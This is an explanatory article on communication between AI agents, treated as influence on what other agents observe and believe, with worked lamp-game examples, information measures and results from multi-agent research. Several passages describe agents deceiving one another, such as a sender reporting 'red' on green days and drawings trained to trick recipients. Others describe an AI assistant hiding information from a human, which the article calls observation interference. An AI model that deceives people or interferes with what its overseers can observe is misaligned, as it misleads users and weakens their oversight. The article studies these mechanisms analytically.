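# Communication between AI agents as influence on what other agents observe and believe

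## Observations, beliefs and messages

Communication between AI agents is the exchange of signals among systems that each perceive part of a shared world and choose actions to achieve an objective. The agents may be robots, game-playing programs, or language models that write to one another in ordinary text. A message is an action for its sender and an observation for its recipient. The sender can therefore choose a message as it chooses its other actions, by predicting how it will affect what the recipient later observes, believes and does. Agents can use this influence to coordinate on a common task, or to persuade or deceive an agent whose interests differ from their own.

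### Two robots and a lamp

Suppose two robots work in separate rooms. Robot A's room has a lamp that shines either red or green for the whole day. Robot B cannot see the lamp. Its room has a red button and a green button, and both robots earn one point if B presses the button that matches the lamp. A can send B one word by radio, "red" or "green".

The *state* of this small world is everything true of it at a given moment, including the lamp's colour and the robots' positions. An *observation* is what one agent perceives at one step. B's observation is partial, because its room looks the same whether the lamp is red or green. A single observation often isn't enough to determine the state, so an agent works from its *history*, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Its *policy* is the rule that turns a history into probabilities of actions. B's policy might be to press the red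 button with probability 0.95 if the last word over the radio was "red". The *reward* is the number an agent receives after each step, here one point or none. An agent aims for a high total reward over time, usually discounting later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a point that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86.

Researchers call this kind of world, where several agents act and each sees only part of it, a *partially observable Markov game*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' current actions. Some authors call the same model a "partially observable stochastic game" (*Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, 2024). Murphy describes the steps of such a game in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Each agent draws an action from its policy, given its own history.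 The world moves to a new state, which depends on all the actions together. Each agent then receives its own observation and reward, and extends its history. A's radio word fits into this loop without any additions to the model, because it is part of A's action at one step and part of B's observation at the next.

The rewards determine which messages are worth sending. As long as the robots share their points, the game is cooperative and A gains by helping B. If A instead earns a point whenever B presses red, while B still earns a point only for matching the lamp's colour, their interests coincide when the lamp is red and conflict when it is green. A might try to persuade B by choosing which accurate information to pass on, or deceive B by sending "red" when the lamp is green.

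In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a game for language models, based on the video game Among Us, that combines cooperative and hostile motives. Crewmates move around a grid of rooms doing tasks and see only their own room. One player, the imposter, knows everyone's role and kills crewmates. When a player reports a body, the survivors talk and then vote to eject a suspect. Crewmates benefit from pooling what they saw, while the imposter has reason to avoid suspicion.

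### Learning from a sensor and from a speaker

A *belief* is an agent's probability distribution over what it cannot see. Suppose that A's camera is imperfect and reads the lamp's true colour 80% of the time. Before looking, A gives red and green a probability of 0.5 each. Bayes' rule gives its belief after a reading:

p(state | observation) = p(observation | state) × p(state) / p(observation)

The camera reads red with probability 0.8 if the lamp is red and 0.2 if the lamp is green. If A's belief in red starts at 0.5, a red reading raises it to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. The result also depends on the starting belief. If A knew that the lamp is red only one day in five, the same reading would raise its belief in red to only (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

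Now B, starting from 0.5, hears "red" over the radio. The lamp did not produce this word. A did, so B has to reason about A as well as about the lamp. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, sets the update on a sensor reading beside the update on a message and finds that a listener needs two further quantities. One is how well informed the speaker is, that is, how closely its beliefs follow the state. The other is how the speaker's message depends on what it believes, which Gmytrasiewicz calls sincerity. In the lamp game they combine as follows, with the sum running over the beliefs A might hold:

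p(message | state) = Σ p(message | A's belief) × p(A's belief | state)

In the version where A profits from red presses, suppose B knows that A's camera is right 80% of the time, and that A sends "red" 90% of the time when its camera reads red and 30% of the time when it reads green. If the lamp is red, A sends "red" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the lamp is green, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. When B hears "red", it raises its belief that the lamp is red from 0.5 to 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.42) = 0.65. If A had simply passed on its readings, hearing "red" would have raised B's belief to 0.8.

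B may also be unsure what kind of speaker A is, in which case one message changes two beliefs. Suppose B assigns a probability of 0.75 to A passing on its readings and 0.25 to A sending "red" every day. Hearing "red" raises B's belief that the lamp is red to 0.68. It also raises B's belief that A always sends "red" from 0.25 to 0.40, because a speaker of that kind sends "red" more often than one that passes on its readings. A single "green" would reduce that second belief to 0.

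Gmytrasiewicz works through a longer case, the Tiger game. Two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. An agent that listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 60% of the time. If an agent on its own hears three growls in a row from the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.69, then 0.77. If it has heard only two growls from the left, but a sincere partner then tells it that the partner's belief in "left" is 0.6, its belief also rises to 0.77. The agent knows that its partner started from 0.5 too, so it infers that the partner must have heard a growl of its own, and it updates as if it had heard that growl itself. Averaging the partner's 0.6 with its own 0.69 would instead have made it less confident.

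If both agents keep hearing growls from the left and reporting their beliefs, they reach 0.94 confidence at the fifth time step, while a lone agent would need until the eighth. When the partner later reports 0.77, the recipient avoids counting evidence twice by allowing for the part of that confidence that came from its own earlier message. All of this depends on the recipient knowing that its partner is sincere and how well the partner hears. If the partner might have different rewards, the same message could be an attempt to get the recipient to open the tiger's door, and the recipient then has to consider what the partner believes about the recipient.

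### How far a belief moves

*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence of P from Q measures the effect of a message, where Q is the recipient's belief before the message and P is its belief after. The divergence is zero if the two are the same, and its unit is the bit when the logarithms are to base 2. When B's belief in red goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the divergence is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. When it goes from 0.5 to 0.65, the divergence is about 0.07 bits. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping them in the first example gives 0.32 bits. The formula also applies to action probabilities, such as B's chance of pressing each button.

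*Mutual information* is a property of two variables, such as the lamp's colour and A's word, rather than of a single message. It measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

For a recipient that updates correctly, it equals the average KL divergence over the messages it might receive. The A that shades its reports sends "red" 60% of the time, which moves B by 0.07 bits. It sends "green" the other 40%, which lowers B's belief in red to 0.275, a move of 0.15 bits. The weighted average is 0.10 bits. The table compares this with other ways of reporting, all with the same camera and a B that knows A's policy.

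| How A reports | B's belief in red after "red" | B's belief in red after "green" | Mutual information of word and lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on its reading | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 bits |
| Shades towards "red" | 0.65 | 0.275 | 0.10 bits |
| Always sends "red" | 0.50 | never sent | 0 bits |
| Always sends the opposite | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.28 bits |

If A always sends the opposite of its reading, its messages are as informative as truthful ones, because B can reverse them. B gets less information when A's messages depend less on what A has seen.

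The two measures give different results when B is wrong about A. Suppose that A always sends "red" and B treats each message as a report of A's camera readings. The mutual information between word and lamp is zero, yet every message moves B's belief by 0.28 bits, whether the lamp is green or red. A large shift in a recipient's belief is therefore no evidence that the recipient has learned anything true.

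### Learning a policy from rewards

The calculations so far took the agents' policies as given. *Reinforcement learning* methods find a policy by trial and error, using the rewards that follow an agent's actions. *Policy gradient* methods do this by making small changes to the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers that determine the policy's action probabilities. Murphy describes the basic version, called REINFORCE. The agent acts for one episode, and for each action aₜ the algorithm computes Gₜ, the sum of discounted rewards from that step on. It then changes the parameters in proportion to Gₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ), where π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy gave to that action after history hₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) points in the direction of parameter change that raises the log of that probability fastest. Actions followed by high rewards become more probable. In practice, programmers often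 subtract a baseline from Gₜ, such as the reward the agent would normally expect from that point, to make the updates less noisy.

In a version of the lamp game, A plays a high or a low tone instead of sending one of the two words. The tones mean nothing at the start, and both robots begin by acting at random, so B matches the lamp half the time by luck. If the high tone happens to come before a correct red press slightly more often than before a correct green one, the updates make A more likely to play it when the lamp is red and B more likely to press red on hearing it. Each change strengthens the other, and the tone comes to carry information about the lamp, though the opposite convention would have worked just as well.

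Learning among several agents is harder than learning alone. As Murphy notes, each agent's environment includes the other agents' policies, so that environment keeps changing as they learn, even if the physical world follows fixed rules. The value to A of playing the high tone depends on how B currently responds to it. Sarkar and colleagues add that a single reward at the end of a long game gives a beginner little basis for judging which of its messages helped, or for working out what other players' messages mean.

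### Language models as agents

A language model takes a string of text and computes a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. It fits the definition of an agent when its text context serves as its history and a program carries out what it writes. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) describes how this works in games where every observation is a string of text. A template turns the observation into a prompt, the model generates a reply, and a parser extracts an action from the reply. If the parser finds no valid action, a fallback rule applies, such as doing nothing. The paper treats the template, model, parser and fallback rule together as the policy, so changing the template can change the agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same.

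Policy gradients also work on such agents. Dilkes and colleagues used a policy gradient method to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. The model did 50% better than a 72-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for the task. But their training runs varied a good deal, and the gains carried over unevenly to other games.

Researchers differ on what counts as one action. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training agents, defines an action as everything the model writes in one call, so a whole message is a single choice. Sarkar and colleagues treat each token as an action, which makes a sentence a sequence of choices. The history can also be shorter than the definition suggests. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that have access to only a bounded window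 of their past interaction. A message that has dropped out of the window can no longer affect what the agent does, unless some trace of it remains in the text still inside the window.

A language model does not normally state its beliefs as probabilities, so experimenters have to elicit them. In the Among Us experiments, the game program asks each crewmate, before the discussion and between messages, whom it would vote for if it had to vote immediately. Comparing a crewmate's answers before and after a message shows how the message affected its belief about who the imposter is.

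In these experiments, a player's history is one long string containing its observations of the rooms, its own actions and everything the other players have said. The model receives both a sighting of a body and another player's claim to have seen one as tokens. Bayes' rule handles the difference between them through the speaker's knowledge and sincerity, but the model has to work it out from the wording and labels in its context.

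## A message as one agent's action and another agent's observation

The radio in the lamp game is a channel that carries only messages. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) gives a general way to add such a channel to a game that lacks one. The sender now chooses both an ordinary action and a message, and the recipient observes both a reading from the world and a message. The probabilities of the readings stay the same, and the recipient always receives the message the sender chose. Nothing else in the game depends on messages, so they can affect the state and the rewards only through what the recipient does after receiving them.

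### The sender as part of the recipient's sensor

An *observation function* gives the probability of each observation in each state. If B's reading r and A's message m are independent given the state, B's observation function is

p(r, m | state) = p(r | state) × Σ π_A(m | h) × p(h | state)

where π_A is A's policy and the sum runs over the histories h that A might have. In the version where A shades its reports towards "red", the sum for the word "red" is 0.78 on a red day and 0.42 on a green day. B uses these numbers just as A uses the 0.8 and 0.2 of its camera. But the camera's numbers come from its hardware, while B's depend on A's policy.

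What B observes in a given state therefore changes when A learns. Suppose A passes on its readings and B has learned to press whichever button A names, which earns B an average of 0.8 points a day. If A starts sending the opposite of each reading, B's average drops to 0.2 until B relearns, then returns to 0.8. To B, it is as if someone had rewired a sensor. Researchers call such a problem *non-stationary* because the rule linking states to observations changes over time.

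Emmons and colleagues prove that B can still form calibrated beliefs (things it considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time) if it knows the game and A's fixed policy. If A changes its policy between rounds, knowing the initial policy and the rule for updating it is enough. Having a calibrated probability distribution over A's possible policies is also enough. In practice, an agent seldom knows this much about how another agent was trained.

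When A's policy is fixed, B's problem reduces to a single-agent one. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) make this reduction in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* by adding A's whole history to the hidden state. B then faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the single-agent version of the games described earlier, and standard methods can find B's best response. The probability of moving to a new hidden state is the product of three factors: the chance that A's policy picks a given action, the chance that the world moves to a given state, and the chance that A then makes a given observation. The drawback is that the number of histories grows quickly. If A has two possible actions and two possible observations per step, it has more than a million possible histories after ten steps.

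B rarely needs all this detail. Oliehoek and colleagues let it model only a local part of the world, which must include everything that directly affects its own observations and rewards. Any outside variable that acts on this local part is an *influence source*. For each step, B needs the probability distribution of the influence sources, given whatever in its own local history helps to predict them. They prove that these distributions are a *sufficient statistic* for A's policy, so B can compute an exact best response from them and its local model.

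In one example, a satellite can plan a route for a Mars rover. The satellite's choice depends on its battery, which it may need to save for other rovers. The rover can ignore these details if it knows how likely a plan is to arrive at each step, given whether and when one has already arrived. Working out these probabilities can itself be a hard inference problem, though. "Influence" here covers anything outside B's local model that B has to predict, even if it never changes what B does.

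### Models of a team that can send messages

Two models of cooperative teams represent messages separately from other actions. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, divide each step into two phases. Each agent first receives an observation, updates its belief and chooses a message. It then receives its teammates' messages, updates its belief again and chooses an action in the world. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, and every agent knows this. The team's reward is the sum of a reward for actions and a reward for messages. The second is never positive, so a message can be worth sending only because of how it changes the recipients' beliefs and later actions.

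Pynadath and Tambe's model, COM-MTDP, can also check existing rules for when teammates should talk. They applied it to STEAM, a coordination system that takes the drawbacks of sending messages into account, and found that STEAM tends to send unnecessary ones in a significant range of settings.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) extends the *decentralized POMDP*, or Dec-POMDP, a model in which several agents share one reward but each has its own observations. The extended model, the Dec-POMDP-Com, adds a set of messages and a penalty for sending each one. Every agent has one policy for acting and another for communicating. An agent with nothing to transmit sends the *null message*, which has no penalty.

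They then ask what a team's agents should tell each other. Suppose that the agents' observations together determine the state, that the agents exchange messages jointly, and that all messages except the null one cost the same. Then no language can improve on the best result the team could get by reporting observations, though instructions or promises might make planning easier. This changes if some messages cost less than others. For example, two robots trying to meet might do better to send one coordinate instead of two, or only their distance from a landmark.

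Goldman and Zilberstein also show that, under the same conditions, actions and observations can express everything a separate channel could. They add one bit to the state. When the bit is 1, each agent's available action is to report its last observation, and the other agent's next observation is that report. The bit then returns to 0 and ordinary actions resume. This turns a team problem with messages into a slightly larger one without them.

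Both models assume shared rewards. Communicative interactive POMDPs drop this assumption and let each agent hold beliefs about the others' beliefs. In Markov signalling games, a sender informs a recipient with different interests.

### How hard it is to find the best policies

Messages can make a team's planning problem much easier, but only if sending them carries little penalty. Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with problem size. Algorithms can solve problems in P in polynomial time, check solutions to problems in NP in polynomial time, and solve problems in PSPACE with a polynomial amount of memory. The hardest problems in NP and PSPACE probably take more than polynomial time to solve, and the hardest in NEXP certainly do. The table combines results from Pynadath and Tambe and from Goldman and Zilberstein for teams of at least two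 agents that plan over a limited number of steps. Each problem is among the hardest in the class shown.

| What the agents observe | No messages, or costly ones | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent observes the whole state | P | P |
| Their observations together determine the state | NEXP | P |
| Even together, their observations leave the state uncertain | NEXP | PSPACE |
| They observe nothing | NP | NP |

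The drop in the last column occurs because, when messages carry no penalty, a team can do no better than to share every observation. Suppose another policy, with silences or even lies, earned the team a certain reward. Teammates who had heard every observation could work out which messages that policy would have produced and act as they would have on those messages, so full sharing is at least as good. A team that shares everything is in effect a single agent with many sensors, so its planning problem is as hard as a single agent's.

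A cost for sending messages removes this shortcut, because each agent now has to decide whether a message is worth sending. In the worst case, the cost is so high that no agent should ever send one, and the team faces the same problem as it would without communication. These worst-case results concern finding the best possible policies when the rules of the game are known. A particular team may find good policies much faster.

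Agents that learn don't know the rules in advance, and they have to work out what to share while they learn how to act. Liu, You and Zhang (2026) study when this is feasible in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*. An *information structure* describes who knows what and when. It is *quasi-classical* if, whenever one agent's action affects another agent that acts later, the second agent acts knowing what the first knew when it acted. The paper applies this condition to the information that the agents share automatically, before any messages they choose to send. The lamp game meets the condition because A only sends words. If A could also look at the lamp and then repaint B's walls, the game would meet it only if B automatically learned what A had seen.

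Structures that fail the test can make learning to communicate intractable. Liu and colleagues prove that finding even nearly optimal policies for such structures is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. When messages carry a high penalty, the agents cannot share enough to make the structure pass the test.

Passing the test isn't enough either. The paper adds a requirement that the team's combined observations be informative about the state, and three further conditions:

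- An agent decides what to share using only information that all the agents already have.
- Agents do not store or share past actions that had no effect on the state.
- If any one agent's observations are left out, those of the others still respond to every difference in how likely the various states are.

Without either of the first two conditions, the problem is NP-hard, and without the third, it is PSPACE-hard. If all the conditions hold, Liu and colleagues give algorithms that, for several kinds of information sharing, need only *quasi-polynomial* time and data, meaning growth that is faster than polynomial but slower than exponential.

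The condition on deciding what to share makes the problem tractable partly by limiting how agents can communicate. A may follow the rule "send my reading on even days", but not "send my reading only if it is red", because under the second rule B would learn something from A's decision to share as well as from the reading itself.

### Four ways to affect what another agent observes

Besides using a radio, A can affect B's observations by doing something useful for its own sake that B happens to see, by changing the part of the world that B is about to see, or by interfering with B's sensor. An *influence diagram* helps to tell these apart. It is a drawing of a game with circles for chance events, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a rectangle shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

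The version of the lamp game where A is rewarded when B presses red can be drawn as a diagram. A circle represents the lamp, rectangles represent A's word and B's button, and two diamonds represent the robots' rewards. An arrow runs from the lamp to A's word, because A looks at the lamp before it speaks, and another runs from A's word to B's button. No arrow runs from the lamp to B's button, because B cannot see the lamp. B's button has arrows to both rewards, and the lamp has an arrow to B's reward. Every path from A's word to A's reward passes through B's button.

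Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, ask which paths have to exist for an agent to care what it chooses. They assume that agents respond differently to two pieces of information only if the difference matters to their decision. Four patterns then cover every case. Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, describe them informally and give an algorithm that finds them in a diagram:

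- *Direct effect*: the agent's choice affects its own reward without passing through anyone else's decision.
- *Manipulation*: A changes what B's options are worth to B, and B responds by doing what A wants.
- *Signalling*: A knows something that matters to B, and B infers it from what A does.
- *Revealing or denying*: A controls how much B finds out about something, whether or not A knows it too.

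The table applies them to the lamp game.

| What A does | What changes for B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a word by radio | The message in B's observation | Signalling |
| Passes B's door to fetch a tool that it needs only on red days | B's reading, which now depends on what A knows | Direct effect and signalling |
| Replaces the bulb with a red one while B watches | The state | Manipulation |
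| Opens or closes a shutter through which B could see the lamp | How closely B's reading follows the state | Revealing or denying |

"Manipulation" need not involve deceit here. After A changes the bulb, B correctly believes the lamp is red and presses red because doing so now earns a reward. If A instead puts a red filter over B's window, B may believe the lamp is red when it is still green.

Emmons and colleagues define this last kind of action for an AI assistant and a human who share a reward, but the definition applies to any recipient. An action *interferes* with the recipient's observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the state and immediate rewards but given the recipient a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if you could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, for instance by blurring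 the first or deleting part of it.

Whether an action informs or obscures can depend on the policy behind it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions will work with the user's other software, but it can only hide entries from the list. The best policy is to hide every version that won't work. Hiding an entry counts as interference, because anyone could produce the shorter list from the full one. But a user who knows the policy can tell from the shorter list exactly which available versions are compatible, which the full list wouldn't show.

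The paper therefore applies the definition to whole policies as well as single actions. Some cooperative games have no optimal solution without interfering actions, but all of them have an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. If the assistant has a free and unlimited channel to the human, there is also an optimal solution without any interfering actions, because the assistant can tell the human what it knows. Emmons and colleagues warn that real messages take time to read and that recipients may misunderstand them.

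They also describe a case where hiding information helps for a different reason. A user has to choose between two command flags. One is worthless, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with an average of 4. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better flag. Suppose the user makes more mistakes when the flags seem close in value, choosing each with probability proportional to e raised to its expected value. The user then gets about 3.93 on average from the summary and 3.86 from the manual, because with the manual most mistakes happen when the better flag is worth only 1. Neither side has any private information in this example. The summary does better only because the user makes mistakes, and a user who always picked the better flag would do equally well with either page.

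### Signals that look like the rest of the world

*Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, a 2025 Brown University study by Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris, describes *signification games*, in which a recipient sees a greyscale image and chooses an action. The image comes either from the environment or from another agent, which knows the right action and draws a few curves on a canvas. The same neural network interprets both kinds of image. B has so far been able to tell a message from a reading, but in the basic version of these games the recipient cannot tell which kind of image it has received.

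Five agents first learned on their own to recognise handwritten digits, then gradually began to receive each other's drawings. When senders earned rewards for tricking recipients into acting, and recipients lost reward by reacting, the drawings became increasingly convincing copies of real digits. When both sides gained from successful communication, the drawings at first looked vaguely like digits, then drifted into abstract symbols as recipients came to see mostly drawings instead of images from the environment, so a drawing no longer had to resemble a real digit to be understood.

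Copying works only if the sender can draw something close enough to the real thing. In a second set of experiments, ten agents used three curves to refer to ten kinds of photographed object, including palm trees, spiders and rockets. For most of the objects, the agents couldn't make a drawing convincing enough to trigger the response that a photograph would. Spiegel and colleagues call this distance between what a sender can draw and what a recipient will recognise a *signification gap*. To the agent they examined, early scribbles looked most like spiders and least like palm trees. Agents that relied on reward alone struggled for hundreds of rounds of training.

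Other agents reasoned about each other. A sender made several drawings and chose the one that its own network matched most strongly to the intended object and least to the others. A recipient inferred which object would have led a sender to make the drawing, allowing for some objects being hard to draw. A scribble could mean "palm tree" without looking much like one, because it looked even less like what a sender would draw for a spider. These agents could communicate roughly half of the objects almost immediately, and reached high success rates after about 300 rounds.

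The gap therefore limits what a recipient will understand without either a lot of learning or a model of the sender. The successful agents also had the advantage of knowing which images came from other agents, so they could interpret a drawing as a drawing. Each agent used its own network as a model of the other agents' networks, which works well only among agents that perceive things in much the same way.

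### Silence and ignored messages

Silence can be a message. In Goldman and Zilberstein's model, an agent that transmits nothing has still chosen the null message, and its teammate observes that choice. Suppose that A, with its 80% accurate camera, uses the radio only when the camera reads green. A stays silent with probability 0.8 if the lamp is red and 0.2 if it is green, so silence raises B's belief in red from 0.5 to 0.8, as the word "red" would. B gets the same information as before from half as many words, which is an advantage if sending words carries a penalty.

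This depends on B knowing when to expect a word and on the radio working. If the radio loses one word in ten, A's silence raises B's belief in red only to about 0.75, because B may have missed a "green". If the radio is dead, B hears nothing whatever the lamp's colour, so its belief stays at 0.5. A's silence then carries no information, because A has no alternative to it.

An agent can also withhold information by not acting. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant knows that a door is locked. If it visibly tries the handle, the human learns this too. If it leaves the door alone, the effect on the world is the same but the human learns less, so leaving it alone counts as interference at the level of the policy.

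A message can also change what an agent believes without changing what it does. Suppose that B has good reason to be 95% sure that the lamp is red, and that A sends B three independent camera readings of "green", a few minutes apart. The first lowers B's confidence in red to 83%, the second to 54%, and the third to 23%. B would still press red after each of the first two messages and would switch to green after the third. An observer who looked only at B's choice of button would conclude that the first two messages had no influence, although without them the third would not have changed B's choice.

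B might also ignore A completely, keeping the same beliefs and action probabilities whatever word A sends. The word is still a message, because it is A's action and part of B's observation, but its influence is zero. A then has no reason to prefer one word to another, since all lead to the same expected reward. Antos and Pfeffer call such a decision *unmotivated*. Their algorithm looks for decisions that fit none of the four patterns and replaces each with a random draw. These decisions are unmotivated because of how the game is built. Any equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the original, as long as the agents choose at random wherever the algorithm did.

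The algorithm would leave the lamp game unchanged, because its diagram contains the signalling pattern even while B isn't listening. Pfeffer and Gal proved only that, when a pattern is present, the agent would care about its choice under some payoffs and probabilities. The arrow from A's word to B's button means that B could respond to the word, but whether it does depends on B's policy. If B later learns to listen, the same word from A will begin to influence B.

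## Measuring how far a message changes its recipient

The influence of a message is the difference it makes to the agent that receives it. To measure it, an experimenter holds the rest of the recipient's situation fixed, replaces the message with others the sender could have sent, and compares the recipient's action probabilities in each case. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formula for this as part of a method that rewards agents for influencing others. If B receives message m in situation z, then

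influence of m = D( p(a | m, z) ‖ Σ p(m′ | z) p(a | m′, z) )

where D is the KL divergence and a is B's action. The distribution on the left is how B acts after the message it received. The one on the right is the average of how B would act after every message m′ that A might have sent, weighted by A's probability of sending it.

Suppose B stands at a fork in a corridor, and A plays a high or a low tone with equal probability. B goes left with probability 0.9 after the high tone and 0.1 after the low one, so the average is 0.5. The influence of the high tone is

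0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

and the low tone has the same influence by symmetry. If B always went left after one tone and right after the other, each would have an influence of 1 bit, the most that two equally likely messages can have. If B ignored the tones, the influence would be zero.

The result depends on how often A sends each message as well as on how B responds. If A plays the high tone 90% of the time, B's average probability of going left rises to 0.82. The high tone's influence then falls to 0.04 bits and the low tone's rises to 1.79, although B responds to each tone as before. When A sends one message nearly all the time, B's response to that message makes up most of the average, so the two can't differ much. Experimenters can avoid this by comparing B's response to each message with its response to a fixed alternative such as silence, but then they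 have to ask how B interprets silence.

### Observing a message and intervening on it

A record of what A sent and what B did is often not enough to measure influence. Suppose that both robots can see the lamp and that B's radio is unplugged. Each day A sends the lamp's colour and B presses the matching button. In the record, B presses red whenever A has sent "red", and the mutual information between word and button is 1 bit, even though B has never received a word. The lamp is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things vary together when neither affects the other.

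The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do-operator* to distinguish these cases. The ordinary conditional probability p(B presses red | "red") is how often B presses red on days when A happens to send "red". The probability p(B presses red | do("red")) is how often B would press red if an experimenter made A send "red" whatever the lamp's colour. With the radio unplugged, the conditional probability is 1. But the probability is 0.5 under both do("red") and do("green"), because the lamp is red on half of all days, so the word has no influence on what B presses.

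Comparing only days on which the lamp was the same colour cannot separate the message's effect from the lamp's, because A always sends "red" on red days, so the record contains no red day with the word "green". To separate the two effects, someone has to change the message deliberately, or A has to vary its messages at random occasionally.

An intervention gives an average effect over situations. A *counterfactual* question is about one occasion: given everything that was true on Tuesday, how would B have acted if A had sent "green"? Suppose the radio now works, and a shutter hides the lamp from B on half of all days. On those days B presses the button A names with probability 0.95. On the other days B looks at the lamp and ignores the radio. Over all days, the probability that B presses red is 0.725 under do("red") and 0.275 under do("green"). These figures average over two kinds of day.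 Changing the word from "green" to "red" raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95 when the shutter is closed and has no effect when it is open.

Jaques and colleagues compute how far each message changed its recipient on each occasion, so that an agent can learn which of its own messages made a difference. The calculation is exact because they built the agents and can store every input to the recipient's network. Even so, the result is a pair of probability distributions. If B chooses at random between two buttons, the calculation shows how the odds would have changed, but not which button B would have pressed that time.

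### Holding the recipient's memory fixed

B's situation includes its memory. Suppose A sends the lamp's colour twice each morning, and B decides what to do from the first word and ignores the second. B's behaviour still differs greatly between mornings when the second word was "red" and mornings when it was "green", but only because B remembers the first word, which named the same colour. Replacing the second word while leaving that memory in place correctly shows that the second word has zero effect. Jaques and colleagues therefore hold fixed both the recipient's current observation and the internal state of its LSTM, the part of the network that carries information from one step to the next.

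A language-model agent's memory is mostly text, which is easy to copy. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method that resets a team of such agents to any point in its record, replaces one message and reruns everything that follows. Memories from before the message stay the same, but later ones can change, because the message's effect includes those changes and any effects that pass through other agents. The method observes the outcome of the alternative message in an actual run instead of predicting it, so the remaining error is sampling noise. There are far too many possible messages to try them all, so the method has to sample a few.

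What a recipient remembers can reverse a message's effect. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play repeated two-player games. The players exchanged a sentence before each choice between two options. The researchers then replayed 38,400 choices with altered inputs and read the models' action probabilities directly. They used these probabilities to calculate how often they would expect a model to switch options from one round to the next.

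One experiment varied both the partner's last move and the message, which either stressed mutual benefit or put the sender first. For the model Gemma 2 9B, replacing the mutual-benefit message with the self-serving one shifted the expected switching rate by 12 percentage points when the partner had just chosen the first option, and by 24 points in the opposite direction when the partner had chosen the second. Averaging the two cases would hide much of this effect.

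### Average influence and mutual information

The average influence of A's messages in a given situation is each message's influence weighted by its probability:

Σ p(m) Σ p(a | m) log₂ [p(a | m) / p(a)]

Since p(m) × p(a | m) is the joint probability p(m, a), this equals

Σ p(m, a) log₂ [p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a))]

which is the mutual information between A's message and B's action. At the fork, both tones have an influence of 0.53 bits, so the mutual information is also 0.53 bits. When A plays the high tone 90% of the time, it is about 0.21 bits.

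The algebra holds for any record of messages and actions, including the one from the unplugged radio, where it gives 1 bit. The result measures influence only if p(a | m) equals p(a | do(m)). The two are equal if the experimenter assigns the messages independently of everything else that affects B, for instance by tossing a coin. The experimenter can then calculate the average influence from the record alone.

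Pooling different situations can also hide influence. Suppose B must match the lamp on odd days and press the other button on even days, and relies entirely on A's word to learn the lamp's color. The word determines B's action every day, but over a month B presses red after "red" only half the time, and the mutual information between word and button is zero unless the analyst accounts for whether the day is odd or even.

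### Signalling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) names two parts of communication that researchers had often measured as one. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows *positive listening* if some message makes it behave differently than a blank message would. In the example of the unplugged radio, A signals but B doesn't listen. The reverse happens when A always sends "red" and B believes it each time.

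Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening in agents they had trained. Pairs of small neural networks played a game with new random payoffs in every round. Both players saw all the payoffs, exchanged symbols and then acted. When each player had two possible actions, one network learned to signal clearly what it was about to do. The mutual information between a network's symbol and its own next action averaged 0.20. It was still 0.20 in new pairs trained with their symbols replaced by random ones before delivery, so a benefit to the players cannot explain why the signalling developed. In 89% of test games played by the original pairs, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other player's action. When each player had eight possible actions, the figure was 99.9%.

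The signalling arose because each network used the same inner layers to choose its action and its symbol. As those layers learned to separate situations by which action was best, the symbols came to reflect that distinction, even when the symbol output was untrained. The mutual information fell to 0.03 when acting and signalling used separate networks. The recipients also had little to gain from using the symbols, because the payoffs alone predicted the other player's action about as well as the payoffs and the symbol together.

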